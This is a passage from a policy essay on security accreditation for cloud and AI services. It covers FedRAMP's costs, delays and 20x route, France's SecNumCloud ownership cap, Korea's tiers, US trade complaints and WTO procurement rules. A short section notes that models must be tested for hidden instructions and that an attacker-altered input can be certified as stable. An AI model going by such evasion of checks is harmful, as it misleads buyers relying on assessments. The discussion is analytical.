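Buyers pay attention to security certification. In DSIT's survey, 61 percent of organisations that had held Cyber Essentials said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, as did 23 percent of those that never had. Business customers also began to demand independent security reports though no regulator forced them to, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026).

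Some buyers accept other evidence of security. *No Silver Bullet* (2025) reports interviews with small and medium-sized Danish companies that sell software to other businesses. Some clients asked for certificates but would negotiate, and several companies offered the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The interviewees doubted that a certificate gave complete assurance. One company had done the work for ISO 27001 but didn't buy the certificate, because it was too expensive and the company feared that customers would think less of it if it later let the certificate lapse. A missing certificate is therefore not a reliable sign of poor security, at least among smaller firms.

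Under an international arrangement for the Common Criteria, a standard for testing IT products, member countries recognise certificates issued by other members. Australia is a member, but its own programme accounts for a very small share of certified products, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022). An Australian buyer who wants a certified product therefore usually relies on a foreign assessment.

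FedRAMP has no such standing in the German, French or Japanese schemes, each of which requires its own assessment. A British department has more freedom and could count a FedRAMP certificate as supporting evidence, as long as it covers the version sold in Britain.

*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that, in an international sample, share prices did worse than expected after companies became compliant with ISO 27001, an information security standard. This result is hard to interpret because investors may have been thinking about the cost as much as about security.

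### Monitoring, published evidence and the alternatives

After the criticism of GCC High, Microsoft pointed out that FedRAMP authorisation includes continuous monitoring and that agencies make the final decision about risk. Monitoring largely addresses the complaint that certificates go out of date, but it does less to address what went wrong in 2023, because it covers only what the rules require a provider to measure. It also needs people to read the reports, and FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million when ProPublica investigated.

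Published evidence would help buyers more directly. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that CISA, the US cyber security agency, check every year which of the board's suggested safeguards the big cloud companies had adopted, publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. In 2023 such a list would have shown how Microsoft differed from its competitors, and foreign governments could have read it as easily as the US government. The machine-readable evidence in FedRAMP 20x could serve a similar purpose if providers let foreign customers see it.

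Defenders of accreditation can also argue that the alternative is worse. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services under its own interpretation of the rules, and many agencies still lack the staff to do this well. The cloud may also be safer than the government's old data centres. The Justice Department thought GCC High was an improvement on them. Even the GCC High review produced useful information. One reviewer told Justice officials that every time the team managed to see inside part of the system, it "uncovered an issue".

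But a mark can also do harm if it makes buyers less careful. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's security law for digital products, argues that a mark that no longer tracks security is worse than none, because it shifts risk to the buyers least able to see it. The paper warns that AI agents for cyber security could make certificates false even when assessors follow the process correctly. Whether no mark would be better depends on what buyers would do without one. A large bank might run its own tests, but a small town council would probably rely on the seller's claims.

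### A secure facility and a secure model

An assessor can establish a good deal about a facility through testing, such as whether a cancelled card still opens a door and whether the system records an administrator's login. The results may change after the assessment, but someone can repeat the tests.

A model is harder to certify because its behaviour depends on what people type, and nobody can test every possible input. So the benefits office in the earlier example had to test for hidden instructions itself.

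Researchers have developed mathematical certificates for some models, mainly ones that sort inputs into categories, which guarantee that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. *Position* (2025) warns against treating such a certificate as a guarantee of security. If an attacker has already altered a picture so that the model confidently gives the wrong label, the method may certify that label as stable. The paper argues that these methods give users reliable information only when they fail to produce a certificate.

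*Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes a broader AI certificate, modelled partly on the graded labels for green buildings. A system that did well on safety and transparency could earn an entry-level label while its developer collected long-term evidence of its benefits. The label would give buyers some information about the model itself, but the assessors would face the same difficulties as FedRAMP's. They would need access to evidence that the developer controls, and they would have to be willing to refuse a label to a model already in wide use.

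## Whether accreditation keeps competitors out

A company may lack a security certificate because its service is insecure, because it can't afford the assessment, because it is still waiting to be assessed, or because its owners make it ineligible. In each case, buyers lose a possible supplier. A company can get past the cost or the delay if it has enough money and time, but a wholly American-owned company can't qualify for SecNumCloud with any amount of either.

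### What accreditation costs

The best figures on the cost of FedRAMP authorisation come from GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). Eight of the 13 providers GAO questioned estimated what they had spent on authorisation between 2020 and 2022. Their estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. Agencies that sponsored a service usually estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000, though the full range was $12,000 to $706,000.

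The providers' cost estimates don't all cover the same things. One provider's figure of $367,000 included only the independent assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Four of the eight estimates left out labour and contractors, so the true average was probably higher. Eight providers, three of them small businesses, told GAO that adapting their services to federal requirements was slow and expensive, and several explained that they had built the services for commercial customers.

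Better cost data is unlikely soon. The law requires regular reviews of assessment costs. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that providers and assessors report these costs, but it dropped the idea a month later. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), companies objected that assessments were private commercial deals, and some commenters warned that firms might falsify their figures. FedRAMP (2026) also abandoned a plan to require pricing information from companies on its marketplace, although nearly all the agencies that commented had welcomed it.

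### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Suppose certification costs $1.5 million, close to the average in GAO's sample, plus $150,000 a year to maintain. Suppose also that a small AI firm and a large cloud company each earn 25 cents of profit per dollar of federal sales, before certification costs. All the numbers except the $1.5 million are invented.

| | Small AI firm | Large cloud company |
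|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from all customers | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Initial cost as a share of that revenue | 15% | 0.015% |
| Expected federal sales per year | $1 million | $50 million |
| Annual profit on them after maintenance | $100,000 | $12.35 million |
| Time to recover the initial cost | 15 years | 44 days |

To recover its money in three years, either company would need the same federal sales:

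($1,500,000 ÷ 3 + $150,000) ÷ 0.25 = $2.6 million a year

That is more than a quarter of the small firm's revenue and a negligible share of the large firm's. In practice the large firm might pay more, because its service is more complicated to assess. But its bill would have to be more than a hundred times higher for it to take as long as the small firm to break even.

A small firm also has to spend the money before it knows whether agencies will buy its service. On FedRAMP's marketplace, the file-sharing company Box has 51 agency authorisations and the security company CrowdStrike has 36, while many other services have one or none. The VA reduces this risk by awarding contracts before certification, so a firm does not have to pay for the assessment until it has a customer.

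### What the wait costs

In late 2024 a newcomer that managed to find a sponsoring agency could expect the whole process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025). The final review alone took more than a year, and nearly 90 services were waiting for it. By September 2025 FedRAMP had cleared the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives GSA's estimate as about five weeks. Neither figure appears to include the months a provider spends preparing.

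The new 20x route accounts for little of the faster pace, since 131 of the 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year came through the older Rev5 route. FedRAMP says it moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board also let reviewers concentrate on giving agencies the information they needed instead of trying to eliminate all risk. Some of the time saved therefore came from a less demanding final review, which may worry buyers who remember GCC High.

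A long wait is especially hard on a small AI firm. If the firm spends $50,000 a month on staff to handle the application, a two-year wait costs $1.2 million, and by the end the firm may have replaced the model it started with.

The sponsorship rule made the wait worse. Four providers, two of them small, told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, and that agencies interested in a product did not want to pay to sponsor it. The VA estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored. Each agency has a reason to let another sponsor a service first and then reuse the result. Agencies are probably most willing to sponsor a supplier they already depend on.

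Established suppliers sometimes avoided the barrier. In early fiscal 2023, nine agencies told the White House budget office that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. Officials at the VA and the Treasury gave GAO several reasons, including that some services were in use before FedRAMP existed, which a new company can't claim.

### Renting someone else's accreditation

A small firm can cut its costs by running its software on an accredited platform and inheriting the platform's security controls. Knox Systems (2026), which sells such a platform, advertises authorisation in less than 90 days at 90 percent lower cost, but gives no calculation to support this.

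If the claim about cost is right and the host takes 10 percent of the firm's federal sales in return for handling maintenance, the small AI firm would pay $150,000 at the start and earn 15 cents on each dollar of those sales. With annual sales of $1 million, it would break even in one year instead of 15. Over five years, renting would be better than getting its own certification unless the firm sold more than $4.2 million a year to federal agencies.

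But a successful tenant may find it hard to leave. It would have to replace the controls it inherited from the host and pay for a new assessment while its government customers waited. The host knows this when it sets the renewal price.

An AI firm may also depend on more than one host. Knox's platform runs in AWS GovCloud, so a firm that uses it depends on both companies, and AWS sells AI services that may compete with the firm's product. FSCAC, a committee that advises GSA on cloud security, drafted a recommendation that large providers offer pre-authorised packages for smaller ones to build on. This would probably bring more AI applications into the federal market, but it would also bring more business to the few large clouds that host them and make it harder for a new cloud company to compete.

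### How many small and foreign firms get in

The available numbers are patchy.

| Scheme | Small firms | Foreign-controlled firms |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Over 30% of providers in January 2018; about 10% in March 2023 | Some hold certifications, but their share is unclear |
| SecNumCloud | Unclear | None, because of the ownership cap |
| CSAP | Unclear | Low tier only, as of March 2026 |

The two figures that suggest a fall in small firms' share of FedRAMP may not be comparable. FedRAMP (2018) published the higher one after talking to small businesses at every stage of the process, so that figure may include some that had not finished. The lower figure, about 30 of almost 300 companies, is an estimate by the programme's acting director in Route Fifty's *FedRAMP, StateRAMP cultivate small biz providers* (2023). A small firm can also leave the count because it grows or a larger company buys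 it. Both figures predate FedRAMP 20x.

Spending data seems more encouraging. GovWin IQ's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* puts identifiable federal cloud spending with small businesses at $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $3.8 billion two years earlier. The publisher, Deltek, sells market research to government contractors. The total could include small businesses that resell Microsoft's cloud, so it is weak evidence of how many small firms hold certifications themselves.

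Foreign ownership doesn't bar a company from FedRAMP accreditation. BlackBerry, a Canadian company, has 21 agency authorisations for its emergency alert service, and Britain's Digital Science has two for Overleaf, a tool for writing scientific papers. FedRAMP's marketplace doesn't list companies by nationality, and even the total number of certified services is uncertain. FedRAMP tested the security inboxes of 662 in July 2026, but its home page showed only 557 in November.

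American companies lead the cloud market almost everywhere, so a low foreign share in FedRAMP would not prove that it kept anyone out. The Korean figure is better evidence of exclusion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell widely to private companies in Korea, so their absence from the higher tiers probably has more to do with the rules than with their products.

None of these figures measures how much the public loses if agencies pay more or get worse service because fewer companies can bid.

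### Washington's complaints about foreign schemes

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers and announced the latest edition on 31 March (USTR, 2026). In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, Geist (2026) counts more than 30 countries that USTR criticises in this edition for restricting data or cloud services, and notes that the term "sovereign cloud" appears in the report for the first time.

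The report objects to SecNumCloud's ownership cap and to Korea's demands for local data, local staff and Korean encryption methods. It also criticises a Canadian proposal to keep government data with providers that foreign law cannot reach. Other complaints have little to do with accreditation. Colombia gives bidders extra points for having data centres in the country, and Japan has a ¥72.5 billion subsidy that largely excludes foreign companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), USTR also complains that in May 2025 Korea's science ministry allowed only Korean companies to bid to supply advanced AI chips and cloud services, which shut out foreign companies whether or not they were accredited.

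Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that USTR treats Canada's proposal much like Turkey's ban on cloud computing in public institutions. USTR never mentions the CLOUD Act, even though the Canadian proposal responds directly to it. The criticism is fair, because a government that claims the power to demand data its companies hold anywhere in the world should expect some foreign customers to look for other suppliers.

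The United States has similar rules. The Pentagon keeps defence data under US jurisdiction and restricts the nationality of staff who can access it. The US government complains about Korean encryption rules, but two providers told GAO that they had to change their encryption to meet a US federal standard. G42 must "become" a US company to keep its easy access to chips.

Most of the Pentagon's conditions concern defence work, while SecNumCloud also covers sensitive civilian data. American rules also let a foreign-owned company do classified work if it puts US citizens in charge of the relevant subsidiary and accepts limits on the parent's control. France does not accept a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary on any terms. The American rules are a good argument against the view that nationality conditions are always illegitimate, but they don't justify applying such conditions to every kind of government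 data.

### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's agreement on services, GATS, largely exempts government purchasing from its rules on market access and equal treatment. A complaint about what ministries buy would therefore fall mainly under the Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA). The GPA binds only the governments that have joined, which include the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the UK. Each member lists which of its agencies and services the agreement covers, so some cloud contracts may be excluded.

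Where the GPA does apply, Article IV forbids a government to treat a locally established supplier worse than another because of its foreign ownership. A mandatory ownership cap appears to do exactly that, so France would need an exception. Article III offers two:

- A government may take any action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in buying arms, or in procurement "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes".
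- A government may take measures necessary to protect public order or safety, among other aims, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

The security exception easily covers a military cloud for secret data. For a system that handles housing benefit claims, France would probably have to rely on public order instead. It would then have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as encryption keys held by the customer, would not be enough.

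GATS becomes more important if a government extends these rules to private companies, as the European Parliament's negotiators want to do for energy and health. Its security exception covers only certain situations, such as supplying the military or an "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel interpreted almost identical wording in the rules on trade in goods and decided that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States has long argued that each government decides this for itself, so it would be awkward for it to ask a panel to overrule France's view of French security.

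A WTO ruling might not settle much, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 and a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing. Direct pressure may be more effective. Geist notes that USTR presents El Salvador as a success because it relaxed its rules on storing credit histories after trade talks with Washington.

### When exclusion is the purpose

Supporters of ownership rules can reply that the rules are meant to keep certain companies out. If a ministry fears an order from a foreign court, the provider's nationality is part of the risk, just as weak physical security would be. The United States applies the same reasoning when it bans DeepSeek from defence contracts regardless of how well DeepSeek protects its servers.

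The argument is stronger for AI services than for storage, because customers who hold their own encryption keys still have to send the model their questions in a form it can process unencrypted, and they can't prevent the service from being shut down.

Governments may also want to keep a domestic supplier in reserve. A French ministry can't switch to a French cloud in an emergency if every French cloud has gone out of business for lack of customers. This makes it hard to separate security from protectionism, because reserving contracts for local companies serves both. A subsidy like Japan's would support local suppliers more openly and leave ministries free to buy the best product, though USTR also objects to such subsidies.

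The fairest way to judge an exclusion is by how closely it matches the security risk. SecNumCloud does quite well because it combines its ownership cap with a ban on technical access by foreign suppliers, but a European provider with a subsidiary in Canada or the United States can qualify and still receive a foreign court order. Korea does worse because its physical separation requirement favours Korean companies, although shared hardware is no more dangerous when an American company owns it. Colombia's extra points for local data centres are even harder to defend on security grounds, because an American company with a data centre in Bogotá would still have to obey American courts.

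Excluding competitors also harms security. A ministry with only two eligible providers may have to accept a weaker product, and it will struggle to drop either one after a breach.

### Recognising results or sharing evidence

Mutual recognition would let a company use one country's certificate in another. Suppose a provider needs four national approvals at $1.5 million each, or $6 million in total. If 70 percent of the work is the same for all four and each country accepts the others' results for that part, the total falls to $2.85 million. The saving would matter most to small exporters.

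But recognising another country's authorisations also means accepting its mistakes. If Germany had accepted FedRAMP authorisations automatically in December 2024, it would have accepted GCC High, which FedRAMP's reviewers said they could not properly assess. GSA says FedRAMP does not decide whether a service is secure enough, so other governments now have even less of a judgement to recognise.

It would be safer for governments to share assessment evidence but make their own decisions. An Australian agency could read the penetration test results from an American assessment and pay only for tests that the assessment didn't include. This already works inside the United States, where FedRAMP recorded 350 new reuses of existing authorisations in fiscal 2025. Sharing across borders would need common formats. One provider told GAO that it had to write entirely new security documents because FedRAMP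 required its own templates.

Companies may be less interested in reusing existing security assessments than expected. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, no participant in the first pilot wanted to reuse an assessment such as SOC 2. But these participants had volunteered to try a new method, so other companies may feel differently. FedRAMP has since made a SOC 2 report enough to apply for its entry-level Class A.

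### Lower tiers and FedRAMP 20x

Graded requirements can help a small firm if the lowest grade leads to worthwhile work. Korea's Low tier lets foreign companies in, but it excludes so much government work that their market is small. FedRAMP's Class A could be more useful, because FedRAMP encourages agencies to use a certified service for more sensitive data than its class suggests, where they judge this appropriate. An agency could start with a Class A product, examine the gaps and accept the extra risk. Cautious officials may refuse, and few services have a Class A certification so far.

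The 20x route most directly addresses delay, since providers no longer need a sponsor. It may also reduce the cost of rebuilding a product. FedRAMP admits that its old requirements effectively forced companies to make separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. The route has already worked for Perplexity, a company founded only in 2022. Will reports that GSA and the Agriculture Department can now use its product.

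It is too early to say that 20x has opened the market to small firms generally. The largest group of applicants in the first pilot sold compliance software, so they had unusual expertise and a good reason to advertise a certificate. Providers also had to involve their engineers heavily. That may suit a young company whose systems already produce records automatically, but an older firm might find it cheaper to pay someone to write documents. Without data on assessment costs, FedRAMP will find it hard to show that 20x is cheaper for anyone.

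Neither 20x nor shared evidence would help a company excluded because of who owns it. Approval of whole countries under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act might help, but an American company would then depend on the US government to accept limits on its own powers, which no cloud provider can promise.
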